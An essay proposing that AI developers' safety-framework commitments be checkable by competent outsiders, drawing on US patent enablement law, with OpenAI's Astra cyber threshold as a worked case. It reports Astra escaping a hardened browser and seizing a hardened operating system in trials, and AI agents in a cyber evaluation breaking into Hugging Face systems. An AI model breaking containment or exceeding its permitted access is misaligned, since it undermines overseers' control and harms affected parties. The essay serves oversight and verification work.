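# Should AI safety commitments be required to enable independent verification?

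## What safety commitments are and what it means to check one

An AI safety framework is a published policy in which a developer (a company that trains advanced AI models) explains how it will find, measure and limit severe risks from those models. These risks include help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that humans can no longer control. A framework consists mostly of commitments, which are individual promises to test a model, protect it, report on it or stop work on it. Developers began publishing frameworks voluntarily, and some laws now require the largest developers to publish them.

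People outside the company often cannot tell whether it has kept such a promise. Patent law addresses a similar problem with a rule called enablement, which requires patent applicants to describe their inventions well enough for a skilled reader to make and use them. Should a safety commitment likewise count only if an outsider could check it?

### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. The first one appeared that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The idea spread at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, had agreed to the same voluntary commitments. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI policy documents,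 *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

Parts of the Seoul text already concern checking. A closing note says "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached," but doesn't specify who should be able to do this. Companies also promised to be open about how they carry out their commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They agreed to share the withheld details with trusted actors such as their home governments. Under the last commitment, companies must explain "how, if at all," outsiders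 take part in assessing whether they adhere to their frameworks, so a company could comply by explaining that no outsiders do.

Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve developers with frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted in *International AI Safety Report* that this was more than double the number at the start of the year. The other eight signatories had done less. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Several of the twelve have since rewritten their frameworks. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google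 DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks, but found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides.

The texts also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Anyone checking a promise therefore has to establish which version was in force at the time in question.

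### One clause, from threshold to consequence

Most frameworks take the form of what a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment calls if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not. The "if" part is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability. Developers run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, to find out whether it has reached the threshold. If it has, it needs safeguards against misuse, theft or harmful behaviour, and the consequence of not having them is usually a pause. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, all commit to safeguards on deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight state conditions for halting development.

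Evaluations often can't show directly whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Carnegie primer gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The ideal test would give two groups of novices the same equipment, give only one group the model, and see who produced a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers run easier tests, such as questions about biology, and reason that a model that fails them is still far from the threshold. Once a model starts passing, these tests no longer show much about how close it is. The primer suggests leaving a buffer, so that protections are due when a model nears the threshold rather than only once it has clearly crossed it.

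OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of risk. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified standards for safeguards and security controls at the Critical level.

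This clause first applied to a real model in the summer of 2026. On August 7, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capabilities in its coming model, Astra, and would slow its development until the right safeguards were in place. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. The evidence included a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and expert-led trials in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards now reduced the risk enough for release.

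It is hard to say whether OpenAI did what the clause requires. The company reports that it delayed parts of Astra's development and paused certain training for two weeks, then continued with smaller-scale work under stricter controls, which is less than a complete halt. The pause also followed a security incident in which AI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. OpenAI does not present the pause as a consequence of Astra crossing the threshold.

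The dates complicate matters further. OpenAI restarted a large training run on August 28, after the "cannot rule out" announcement and before the formal finding. If the duty to halt began with the first, the restart was permissible only if OpenAI had specified its Critical standards by then. *Path to Astra* mentions new safety and security requirements for training, but does not set out a Critical standard as such. If the duty began with the formal finding, the clause did not yet apply in August. The word "specified" matters as well, because on the table's wording the halt ends when OpenAI has written its standards down, whether or not anyone has confirmed that the safeguards meet them. (The framework's introduction is stricter and requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development.)

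OpenAI's account is fairly detailed, but a careful reader who compares it with the clause still cannot tell whether OpenAI kept its promise. None of this shows that OpenAI broke it.

The clause may change. In May 2026, OpenAI published a companion document for California and EU rules and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). By August, the company was rewriting the framework itself, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

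### What a patent is, and the standard it suggests

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, generally twenty years from filing. In return, the inventor teaches the public how to make and use it, so that everyone can do so once the patent expires. The patent's claims define what the owner may exclude others from, and its specification describes the invention and provides the teaching. Suppose an inventor claims every glue that sets under water within a minute, and the specification gives a recipe for one. The claim meets the enablement requirement only if the specification would let a skilled person, a hypothetical competent practitioner, make and use the full range of glues claimed without undue experimentation, meaning more trial and error than the law allows.

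A safety commitment resembles a claim in this respect. It marks out what the developer says it will do, and the developer wants credit for all of it. What corresponds to the specification is everything that would let someone else confirm the promise: the test method, the description of the safeguard, the records. Carried over to AI, the standard would read:

> A commitment is adequate only if a competent outsider, given stated access, could check it without undue effort.

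A competent outsider is someone with the skills of a good evaluator or security auditor whom the developer does not control, so a commitment can meet the standard even if a layperson could not check it. "Stated access" means that the developer says in advance what access the checker would get, which might be a public model, a set of logs, or several weeks inside the company. Undue effort is the analogue of undue experimentation, and it rules out promises that an outsider could check only by rebuilding the developer's whole test programme from hints. "Only if" makes checkability necessary but not sufficient, because a developer could make a promise that anyone could check but that protects nobody, such as running one trivial test before each release.

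The comparison with patents is imperfect because a patent teaches the public, while a full public account of how a model breaks into browsers would help the people the safeguards exist to stop. This is why the standard refers to access rather than publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly explains that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company has begun to give a METR team access like an employee's, and METR will publish its results. A developer can also revise its framework whenever it likes, whereas a patent applicant cannot add new technical content after filing.

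The standard above is borrowed from another field. Nobody appears to have applied enablement to safety commitments by name, so the comparison has to stand on its merits. People wanted checkable promises before the frameworks existed. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, published by Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues in 2020, was written when many AI companies had adopted ethical principles that outsiders had little means of testing. It defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true people can judge using evidence and arguments. It describes ten mechanisms that would help, including outside audits, rewards for finding safety flaws, records of how a system was built, and precise measurement of the computing power a project used.

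Brundage and colleagues asked what tools would make verification possible. An enablement standard would add a minimum requirement for the commitment itself, which they did not propose. How much a framework should have to contain is now a practical question for governments. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) list the level of detail in frameworks among the early design choices California faces in carrying out its AI transparency law.

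### Three demands that the word "vague" runs together

Critics often call safety commitments vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks, says vague commitments make it hard to predict what companies will do, judge whether their planned responses are adequate, and determine whether they have kept their promises. The criticism is fair, but "vague" covers several problems that need different fixes.

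**Can a reader tell what would count as a breach?** That depends on the wording. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and the expert-led trials it describes for Astra involved a browser and an operating system. OpenAI decided that its evidence as a whole was enough. Another developer with the same wording and results could have decided that two targets are not "many", and a reader would have had trouble proving it wrong. Better drafting can fix this without giving anyone access to anything. Patent law has a separate rule for this problem, definiteness, under which a reader must be able to tell with reasonable certainty what a claim covers.

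**Could an outsider carry out the check?** A commitment may be clearly worded even though outsiders can't get the evidence needed to check it. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, which test whether a model can be talked out of its restrictions, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure is exact, but readers of the post don't have the requests, so they can't tell how hard they were.

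A goal from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* has the same problem in a milder form. In February 2026 Anthropic committed to building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its protections against chemical and biological weapons misuse. The method had to match or beat the combined findings of participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. This commitment is unusually definite, with a deadline and a standard to meet. But the agreed measure was a report comparing the two sets of findings, and Anthropic itself declared the goal complete in October. The comparison used bounties run against its biological weapons protections, while the goal had also named chemical weapons. An outsider could hardly judge whether that difference matters without seeing both sets of findings.

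**Did the developer have the safeguard when it said so?** A sentence such as "we apply strong protections against theft" could describe protections that have run for a year or ones that are only planned. In its Critical clause, written in April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not yet specified the necessary standards. Where a developer makes no such admission, a reader would need dated evidence, such as configuration records or test results from the time. US patent law has a similar "written description" requirement, under which the specification must show that the inventor possessed the invention at the time of filing.

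The proposed standard is mainly about whether an outsider could carry out the check. It also depends on clear wording, because nobody can check a promise without knowing what would break it. For promises about the present or the past, the check has to cover the time the promise refers to.

### Repeating a test, inspecting a record, auditing a process

"Check" can mean several things. The closest match to patent enablement is repetition, where an outsider reruns the test to see whether the result is the same. An evaluator could conceivably do this for Astra's ExploitBench score, but would need the benchmark, the same tools and settings, and the same level of access, because OpenAI's published results come from Daybreak Blue, a restricted programme for cyber defenders, and not from the version ordinary users get. OpenAI also built a private variant of the test from twenty newer flaws because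 it was concerned that the model might have seen the public material in training. This makes the result more trustworthy but harder to repeat, since an outsider cannot rerun the test without its questions.

Much of what companies promise to do in their frameworks cannot be repeated for an outsider to check. For example, OpenAI says it paused certain training for two weeks. An outsider could only inspect records of that pause, such as logs of which jobs ran on which machines, and would then have to find out whether the logs were complete and who could have altered them.

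An auditor can also check whether a company followed its own process. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. An auditor could establish whether the group met, what evidence it saw, and whether leadership overruled it. That would be good evidence of whether OpenAI follows its own rules but little evidence of whether Astra's safeguards work, since a company can follow every step and still approve a weak safeguard.

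A commitment may be open to one kind of check and closed to another, so a developer that promises "external review" without saying which kind has left out most of what matters. Recent arrangements are starting to specify this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four outside groups that would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The company's protocols cover a secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and the right to publish. Such access would let an assessor read the logs and question the people who made the decisions, which is necessary for checking a promise to pause.

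## How patent law decides whether a disclosure is enough

The United States has required inventors to teach their inventions since its first Patent Act in 1790, so its courts have had more than two centuries to work out how much teaching is enough. Subsection (a) of *35 U.S.C §112. Specification* (2011) now requires a description of the invention, and of how to make and use it, in "full, clear, concise, and exact terms" that will "enable any person skilled in the art" to do the same. Courts added the phrase "undue experimentation," which isn't in the statute, because almost any disclosure leaves the reader something to work out.

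Applying the rule takes four steps, which the claim to one-minute underwater glues can illustrate.

1. Fix the scope of the claim. This one covers any glue that sets in time, including glues with quite different chemistry from the one in the recipe.
2. Identify the skilled person. Here that is an ordinary adhesives chemist, who knows more than a layperson but has no special insight of the inventor's kind.
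3. Ask what the specification teaches that chemist. The inventor can leave out what people in the field already know.
4. Judge the work that remains. If the chemist could get from the recipe to the other glues by routine adjustment, the claim passes. If each new glue would be a research project, it fails.

Scope comes first because nobody can estimate the remaining work before knowing what the claim covers. The US patent office's *Training Materials for Examining Patent Applications* follow the same order, taking up the breadth of the claims and then undue experimentation. An examiner who doubts a disclosure has to give reasons. Once the office has granted the patent, a challenger has the heavier burden of proving by clear and convincing evidence that the disclosure is insufficient.

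### How far a claim may go beyond its examples

Inventors rarely claim only what they have made, and most disputes are about how far beyond their examples they may go. The law allows some imprecision. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Wood v. Underhill* (1847), James Wood had patented a way of making bricks by mixing powdered anthracite coal into the clay. He specified three quarters of a bushel of coal dust for a thousand bricks, but added that some clays might need an eighth more and others no more than half a bushel. The trial judge thought this too vague to support a patent, but the Supreme Court disagreed. Chief Justice Taney wrote that Wood had given a definite general rule, and that his notes on unusual clays would help a brickmaker avoid mistakes. Whether a brickmaker could work from the description was a question for a jury, based on evidence from people in the trade.

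Taney also set limits. If Wood had named the ingredients without any proportions, the patent would have been void. It would also have been void if clays varied so much that every brickmaker had to find the right mixture by experiment, even if no one could have written a better description. (The Court then read the statute as allowing no experiments at all. Later courts allowed a reasonable amount.) AI developers can sometimes offer a similar excuse, that the science of testing models is too young for exact promises. Taney would have refused a patent in such a case. That approach is harder to apply to AI commitments, because the public loses little when an inventor goes without a patent, but may lose something when a developer withdraws a vague but sincere promise.

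Samuel Morse claimed far more than he had disclosed in his telegraph patent. In 1854 the U.S. Supreme Court accepted his first seven claims, which covered things he had described. In the eighth, he declined to limit himself to his own machinery and claimed the use of electric current, "however developed," for printing characters or letters at any distance. The Court held this too broad because it would have covered any simpler way to send writing by electricity that someone might later find, even one that owed nothing to Morse's apparatus.

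The best-documented early example is *The Incandescent Lamp Patent*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1895. William Sawyer and Albon Man had made lamps with conductors of carbonized paper and wood, but they claimed conductors made from any carbonized "fibrous or textile material". The company that owned their patent sued over lamps that used Thomas Edison's bamboo filaments. The main evidence against the claim was Edison's own search for a filament, which covered more than six thousand plant growths. He gave up on ordinary woods after trying thirty or forty. When a strip of bamboo from a palm-leaf fan worked surprisingly well, he sent a man to Japan for more bamboo and tested about forty kinds. He found only about three species of bamboo that were suitable, along with one Amazonian cane that he couldn't get in quantity and one or two fibres from the agave family.

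Bamboo worked because its fibres run nearly parallel and its cells have the right structure. Being fibrous was, if anything, a disadvantage. So Sawyer and Man had not found a quality common to fibrous materials that suits them to lamps, and their readers could find the good ones only by "the most careful and painstaking experimentation". The Court said that discovering such a quality might have justified the broad claim. The ruling did not affect their narrow claim, to carbonized paper.

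In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023) the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to antibodies. Amgen and Sanofi had each developed an antibody that lowers cholesterol by blocking a protein called PCSK9, and each had patented its antibody by amino acid sequence. Amgen also claimed every antibody that binds to a particular region of PCSK9 and blocks it, a class with potentially millions of members. The Congressional Research Service's *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023) explains that Amgen gave the sequences of 26 such antibodies and two methods for finding the rest. The "roadmap" method was to generate a range of candidates and test which ones bind and block. The "conservative substitution" method was to replace selected amino acids in a known antibody and test the result.

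The justices did not dispute that these methods would in theory produce every antibody in the class. But a researcher could not know without testing whether changing one amino acid would destroy the effect, so both methods were trial and error, and the Court dismissed them as "two research assignments". According to JD Supra's *The More You Claim, the More You Must*, the Court compared the patent to a combination lock with 100 tumblers of 20 positions each (about 10<sup>130</sup> settings), whose owner claims every combination that opens it and tells others to find them by trying settings at random.

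Amgen lost because it claimed a large class by stating only the result it wanted. An inventor can still claim millions of things by identifying a feature that reliably makes them work. (Section 112(f) separately restricts some claims written in terms of a result.) Goodwin's *Supreme Court Affirms Amgen Patents' Invalidity in Closely Watched Enablement Case* notes that the Court agreed with Amgen that the total time needed to make every member of a class does not determine whether a disclosure is enough. The Congressional Research Service reports complaints that the ruling puts fundamental discoveries at a disadvantage, because a more important finding tends to cover more antibodies. Defenders of the ruling say a patent should cover what the inventor did, not what someone could do.

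### Which success rate counts

"Undue" is a matter of degree, and the usual guide to it is the Federal Circuit's *In re Wands* (1988), from the appeals court that hears US patent cases. The court listed eight factors:

1. how much experimentation the reader would need
2. how much guidance the inventor gives
3. whether there are working examples
4. the nature of the invention
5. what the field already knew
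6. how skilled people in the field are
7. how predictable the field is
8. how broad the claims are

Jack Wands and his colleagues tried to patent a hepatitis B test that used a type of antibody called IgM, which had to bind to the virus's surface protein with at least a stated strength. Researchers get such antibodies from hybridomas, cells made by fusing an antibody-producing cell with a cancer cell that can divide indefinitely. One fusion experiment yields many hybridomas, which researchers screen for the few they want. The patent office conceded that the methods were well known or adequately described, but it rejected the claims because it thought the methods too rarely produced suitable antibodies.

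Both sides relied on the same data. The team had run ten fusion experiments before filing. The first four produced nothing, which Wands attributed to inexperience, and the other six produced 143 hybridomas whose antibodies bound well in a first screen. The team analysed nine of these further and froze the rest. Four of the nine met every requirement of the claims. Three made a different type of antibody, IgG, and nobody had measured the exact binding strength of the last two. The patent office calculated a success rate of 2.8% by dividing four by 143, while Wands divided four by nine and got 44%.

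The court sided with Wands. It thought it absurd to count the untested cells as failures, because an inventor who made and stored more of them would then look less reliable. Wands also argued that if only four of the 143 were suitable and the team had picked its nine at random, the chance of picking all four would be about one in 130,000. But nobody had shown that the choice was random. The judges also decided that one experiment in this field was the whole attempt to make an antibody, from immunizing the mouse to the final screening. Wands had completed that process three times, including once after filing, and each time had obtained at least one antibody that qualified. In a footnote, the court added that even a 2.8% success rate would not have settled the case, because no numerical cutoff determines whether a disclosure is enough.

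Judge Pauline Newman dissented in part. She agreed that Wands did not have to supply more cell samples, but thought four good examples could not support a claim to the whole class. Her objection somewhat resembles the later reasoning in *Amgen*.

Most of these factors also apply to safety commitments, and they help define "undue effort" in the proposed standard. An outsider trying to confirm a safeguard's success rate would want to know how much guidance the developer gives, whether there is a worked example, and how much results vary between runs. The choice of denominator matters here too, because a safeguard that stops 99% of individual attempts may still stop very few attackers who are free to try a thousand times. A developer that reports the rate without saying what counts as one attempt leaves out much of what a checker needs.

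### What courts have done since *Amgen*

The Federal Circuit said in *Baxalta v. Genentech* (2023) that *Amgen* had not displaced the *Wands* factors, although some lawyers had expected it to. The court still ruled against Baxalta's patent, which claimed antibodies that bind to a blood-clotting protein and increase its activity, as a treatment for haemophilia. The patent disclosed the sequences of eleven such antibodies, and Baxalta's screening had found that only 1.6% of thousands of candidates had the right effect. Baxalta argued, much as Wands had, that its screening was routine. The court found the case materially the same as *Amgen*, because readers would have to make candidates and test them without knowing in advance which would work.

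This is hard to reconcile with *Wands*, where screening was acceptable. One difference is that Wands mostly claimed a way of using antibodies in a test, whereas Amgen and Baxalta claimed the antibodies themselves. That distinction mattered a good deal in the Federal Circuit's *Teva Pharmaceuticals International GmbH v. Eli Lilly and Company* (2026). Teva's patents covered treating headaches with antibodies that block a protein called CGRP. A jury upheld them, the trial judge overruled the jury, and in April 2026 the appeals court reversed the judge. According to Akin Gump's *Patentee Secures Reversal of JMOL on Written Description and Enablement*, the court said that *Amgen* would have been more persuasive if Teva had claimed the antibodies. The antibodies were already well known, and adapting them for use in humans was routine. The remaining question was which ones treat headaches, and Teva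 had disclosed that all the CGRP-blocking ones do.

The ruling may not last. A petition for rehearing, summarized in Fed Circuit Blog's *Teva Pharmaceuticals International GmbH v. Eli Lilly and Co*, asks the full court whether limiting an otherwise inadequate claim to a use can make it adequate. Knobbe Martens' *Well-Known Genus, Novel Method* advises clients that claims to new uses of a known class may face a lower standard, if the decision stands.

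The patent owner fared worse in *Wyeth LLC v. AstraZeneca Pharmaceuticals LP*, which the Federal Circuit decided in July 2026. Wyeth had claimed the treatment of cancer patients with a daily "unit dosage" of a certain kind of drug. It supported the claim with laboratory tests of three compounds on lung cancer cells and with ranges of possible doses, some of them higher than patients can tolerate, according to IP Update's *In vitro data, broad dosage ranges fail to enable patient-treatment claims* (2026). The outcome depended largely on the first step, the scope of the claim. The court read "unit dosage" as requiring more than killing cells in a dish, but less than the full clinical proof that a drug regulator would want. On that reading, Wyeth hadn't taught doctors how to get from the cell tests to a workable dose, and it lost a $107.5 million verdict. The National Law Review points out that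 the court did not discuss the *Wands* factors, so their standing is less secure than *Baxalta* suggested.

Developers who use biology questions as a stand-in for the ability to help build a weapon have a similar gap to bridge.

A patent can fail even when the product works. In December 2025, the Federal Circuit held that Seagen's claims to certain cancer drugs, which link an antibody to a toxin, lacked both adequate written description and enablement, as the companion opinion in *Seagen Inc. v. Daiichi Sankyo, Inc* (2025) records. The law firm Knobbe Martens concludes that even a successful, approved product can't save a patent that leaves others to find the rest of the claimed class by trial and error. Similarly, an AI developer could have excellent safeguards but publish a safety commitment that nobody can check.

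### Technology that arrives after filing

Courts judge enablement as of the filing date, so inventors need not teach what nobody knew then. But their claims can still cover products that use later discoveries, which is in tension with the rule that inventors must teach everything they claim. The Federal Circuit addressed this problem in January 2025, in a case about Novartis's heart drug Entresto. Novartis had claimed giving patients valsartan and sacubitril in combination, and researchers later discovered that the two drugs can form a single complex. A generic manufacturer argued that the patent was invalid because Novartis had not described such complexes. The court upheld the patent because Novartis had taught the combination it claimed and did not have to teach a form of it that nobody had discovered when it filed.

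Morse lost because his patent claim expressly covered methods developed later. The line between the two cases isn't sharp, and lawyers can often move a claim from one side to the other by describing it differently.

The filing-date rule works poorly for safety commitments. OpenAI's Critical threshold was more than a year old when a model first reached it. A test that is hard for one year's models may be trivial for the next year's, and a disclosure that once let an outsider check the promise would then no longer be enough. Someone would have to reassess the disclosure for each new model.

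### Clear boundaries and proof of possession

Definiteness, the rule about clear wording, comes from subsection (b) of the same section of the U.S. Code, which requires claims "particularly pointing out and distinctly claiming" the invention. The leading case, *Nautilus v. Biosig* (2014), concerned a heart-rate monitor for exercise machines. The user held a bar with two electrodes for each hand. The patent described the electrodes as being in a "spaced relationship" to each other but gave no distance. The Federal Circuit had struck down claims only if they were "insolubly ambiguous". The Supreme Court found this test too lenient and replaced it with the current one, reasonable certainty.

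The monitor patent still survived when the case went back to the Federal Circuit in 2015. The court reasoned that the electrodes could not be further apart than the width of a hand, or so close that they became in effect one electrode. Within that range, a skilled person could find the right spacing by testing which spacing cancelled out the electrical noise from the muscles. So a claim can be definite without a number if the reader can find the answer with a test. By that standard, OpenAI's threshold would not need to put a figure on "many" hardened systems, but it would need an agreed way to decide when there are enough.

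For written description, courts instead consider whether the inventor had the invention at the time of filing. In *Ariad v. Eli Lilly* (2010), the patent covered treating cells by reducing the activity of NF-κB, a protein that switches on genes involved in inflammation. The researchers had discovered how the protein works and proposed three kinds of molecule that might reduce its activity, but they had not shown that they possessed molecules that did so across the breadth of the claims. A jury had awarded Ariad about $65 million. The full Federal Circuit took the case to decide whether written description was a separate requirement, held that it was, and found the claims invalid.

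Lilly only needed to show that Ariad had filed something closer to a research plan than an invention, not that nobody could have carried out the proposals. Some critics think the separate written description requirement adds little, since a claim to a class of molecules that the inventor does not possess will usually fail enablement too, as the Seagen claims did.

### When words cannot enable

When an invention depends on living material, even a perfect description may not enable others to make it. A bacterium found in one patch of soil, unlike a chemical compound, can't be synthesized from a written formula. Patent law therefore lets the inventor deposit a sample in a public collection, which supplies it to others once the patent has issued. The Federal Circuit explained in *Wands* that courts have required a deposit when the public could not readily get the starting cells, and also when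 those cells were available but deriving the right ones from them would take undue experimentation.

Wands's team had deposited one of its cell lines at the American Type Culture Collection, so anyone could run the hepatitis test with antibodies from that line. The examiner said the deposit did not support the broader claims, which covered all antibodies of that type, and Wands did not contest the point. The court found the written instructions sufficient without the deposit, so it did not have to decide whether the deposit was adequate.

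A deposit must also be usable. In *T 418/89* (1993), an appeal board of the European Patent Office considered an antibody patent owned by Ortho Pharmaceutical. The deposited culture did not match the written description, and others could reproduce the invention only by going back to the collection repeatedly and using far more elaborate methods than the collection recommended. The board held that this disclosure was insufficient. To keep access open, the Budapest Treaty of 1977, which lets one deposit serve for patents in many countries, requires a collection to keep a sample for at least thirty years.

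The deposit system is probably the most useful part of patent law for AI, because it separates what an inventor must write down from what others must be able to get. A trained model is hard to convey in words for much the same reason a cell line is, and the nearest counterpart to a deposit would be a copy of the model held by a third party. *T 418/89* suggests that any such arrangement should let a competent evaluator run the model without rebuilding the developer's infrastructure.

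### Inventions that their makers cannot explain

Patent offices already deal with machine learning directly. Inventors have never had to understand why an invention works, only to teach others to make and use it. This makes two problems that Rao and Hopfinger (2026) point out in *Disclosing the undisclosable* less of an obstacle than they sound: developers often can't explain why a neural network produces a particular output, and training the same code on the same data twice can yield models that perform differently.

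Applicants fail when they give too little detail about how they built the system. In *Ex parte Lev* (2024), the US patent office's appeal board considered a method for spotting anomalies in unlabelled data using a generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks train against each other. The examiner had listed eighteen kinds of missing detail, including the network's layout, its loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) and any analysis of whether training would converge on a stable result. The applicants replied that the network was a well-known component they could treat as a black box, and that only their way of manipulating the data was new. The board accepted that the field was mature, with more than 10,000 papers on such networks in Google Scholar, and that its practitioners were highly skilled. It still rejected the argument, because the applicants themselves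 had called the task extremely complex and had given no working example.

The board has required less detail about conventional techniques. Rao and Hopfinger contrast two written-description appeals from 2021. In *Ex parte Kirti*, the applicants claimed a model that sorts users into groups, and described the training data, the training method and the intended output. The board found this sufficient because a skilled person could choose any standard model and train it. In *Ex parte Allen*, the applicants claimed a system that scores the drugs on a patient's medication list to decide which to remove. They did not disclose how the system calculated the scores, and suggested that an expert might set the weights or that the system might learn them. The board found this inadequate because the scoring was the supposed invention.

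The same distinction makes sense for safety claims. OpenAI may be unable to explain why Astra refused one harmful request and answered a similar one, but it can still describe the requests, the settings, the number of attempts and the rule for deciding what counted as a refusal. A reference may be enough for a standard method, but an outsider needs the details if the developer invented the method and the safety claim depends on it.

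### Do patents actually teach?

The evidence on whether patents disclose useful information is mixed, though better than their reputation among engineers would suggest. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette surveyed nanotechnology researchers for *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?* (2012). Of 211 respondents, 64% had read patents, and 60% of those who read them for scientific rather than legal reasons said they had found useful technical information. The survey covered only one field and only people who chose to answer, and finding something useful in a patent is much easier than reproducing the invention from it. Ouellette's follow-up survey, *Who Reads Patents?* (2017), again found that researchers learn from patents but think the disclosures could be better.

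*Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) tested whether easier access to patents leads to more patenting. Before the internet, Americans outside Washington mostly read patents in designated libraries, and the patent office added many of these after 1975. The study compared regions that gained a patent library with similar regions that did not, and found that local patenting rose by 8 to 20% after a library opened. The effect was strongest in technologies where patents tend to be more informative. This is fairly good evidence that disclosure helps other inventors, although it does not show that any given patent meets the enablement standard.

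US law lets applicants include "prophetic" examples, which describe experiments nobody has run, provided they do not present them as completed work. Applicants usually mark the difference by tense, using the past for real experiments and the present or future for hypothetical ones. In *Prophetic Patents* (2019), Janet Freilich estimated that at least 17% of the examples in chemical and biological patents are prophetic. Many readers miss the signal. Freilich and Ouellette examined 100 patents that contained only prophetic examples and that scientific authors had cited for a specific point. In 99 cases, the citation did not make clear that the experiment was hypothetical. In *The Replicability Crisis in Patent Law* (2020), Freilich argued that many of the experiments inventors did run would probably fail if repeated, as many published in scientific journals do. No large study appears to have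 tested this by repeating experiments from a sample of patents.

The patent office would not catch such failures, because its examiners have no laboratories and run no experiments. They judge an application from its text, the existing literature and whatever evidence the applicant submits. The data that decided *Wands* came from the inventor's declarations. In *Lev*, the examiner could list what was missing but did not try to build the network. An examiner can therefore judge whether a disclosure looks sufficient to a knowledgeable reader, but can't establish that it works.

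A patent's disclosure usually gets a real test only later, if at all, when someone with money at stake challenges the patent. Edison had a business to build and had already experimented with bamboo, and that work counted against Sawyer and Man. Sanofi and AstraZeneca could pay for years of litigation and expert witnesses because they had valuable drugs to defend. Most patents never attract such an opponent, so their disclosures go untested. If safety frameworks had to meet an enablement standard on paper only, a reviewer could reject those that omit the test method or the success criterion, as the examiner did in *Lev*. To learn whether the reported results are true, someone would still have to repeat the tests or inspect the records, and would need a reason to do it.

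## Promises of a result without a method

Samuel Morse claimed in his patent every use of electric current to print at a distance. This was a functional claim, which covers any way of achieving a stated result without saying how to achieve it. Such claims are valuable to the patent holder because a rival can't avoid them by building a different machine. Many safety commitments have the same form. The developer promises safeguards good enough to keep a risk acceptably low, but doesn't say what the safeguards are or how low is acceptable. Courts have dealt with this kind of wording in patents for more than a century. Unlike a patent, though, a safety commitment restricts the party that makes it rather than other people, so only some of the courts' objections apply.

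### From starch glue to the 1952 Patent Act

In the early twentieth century, furniture makers attached veneers (thin sheets of wood) with animal glue, which needed only three parts of water to one of glue. Starch glues needed four or more, and the extra water warped the wood. An inventor named Perkins solved this by treating the starch chemically so that it absorbed less water. His patent specified how far to treat the starch and how to test the result. But he also claimed, in substance, any starch glue that worked as well as animal glue with about three parts of water or less. The Holland Furniture Company made such a glue from a natural starch outside the range Perkins had specified, and his company sued. In *Holland Furniture v. Perkins Glue* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Holland, holding that an inventor who describes one starch glue that can replace animal glue may not claim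 every other starch glue that can.

The best-known ruling of this kind is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Halliburton Oil Well Cementing Co. v. Walker* (1946). An oil company needs to know how deep the oil is to place a pump properly, and one way to measure this is to send a pressure wave down the well and time the echo. Earlier devices got the distance wrong because they used the speed of sound in open air, which differs from its speed in a well. Cranford Walker noticed that the pipe in a well usually consists of sections of equal length, and that the collars between them return small echoes. Counting these echoes gives the distance to a particular collar, and comparing that collar's echo time with the oil's gives the depth of the oil. To make the collar echoes easier to count, he added a resonator, a tube one third as long as a section of pipe.

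Walker's specification and some of his claims described the tube, but the claims he sued on covered any "means" of tuning the receiver to the collar echoes. Halliburton did this with an electric filter. The Court found the claims invalid because they described the crucial part by what it would do rather than by what it was or how it fitted into the machine. Walker's reading would have barred others from adding any device for picking out those echoes, "now known or hereafter invented," to this type of machine while the patent lasted. It would also have given him more protection for leaving the tube out of the claim than for including it, which the Court would not allow.

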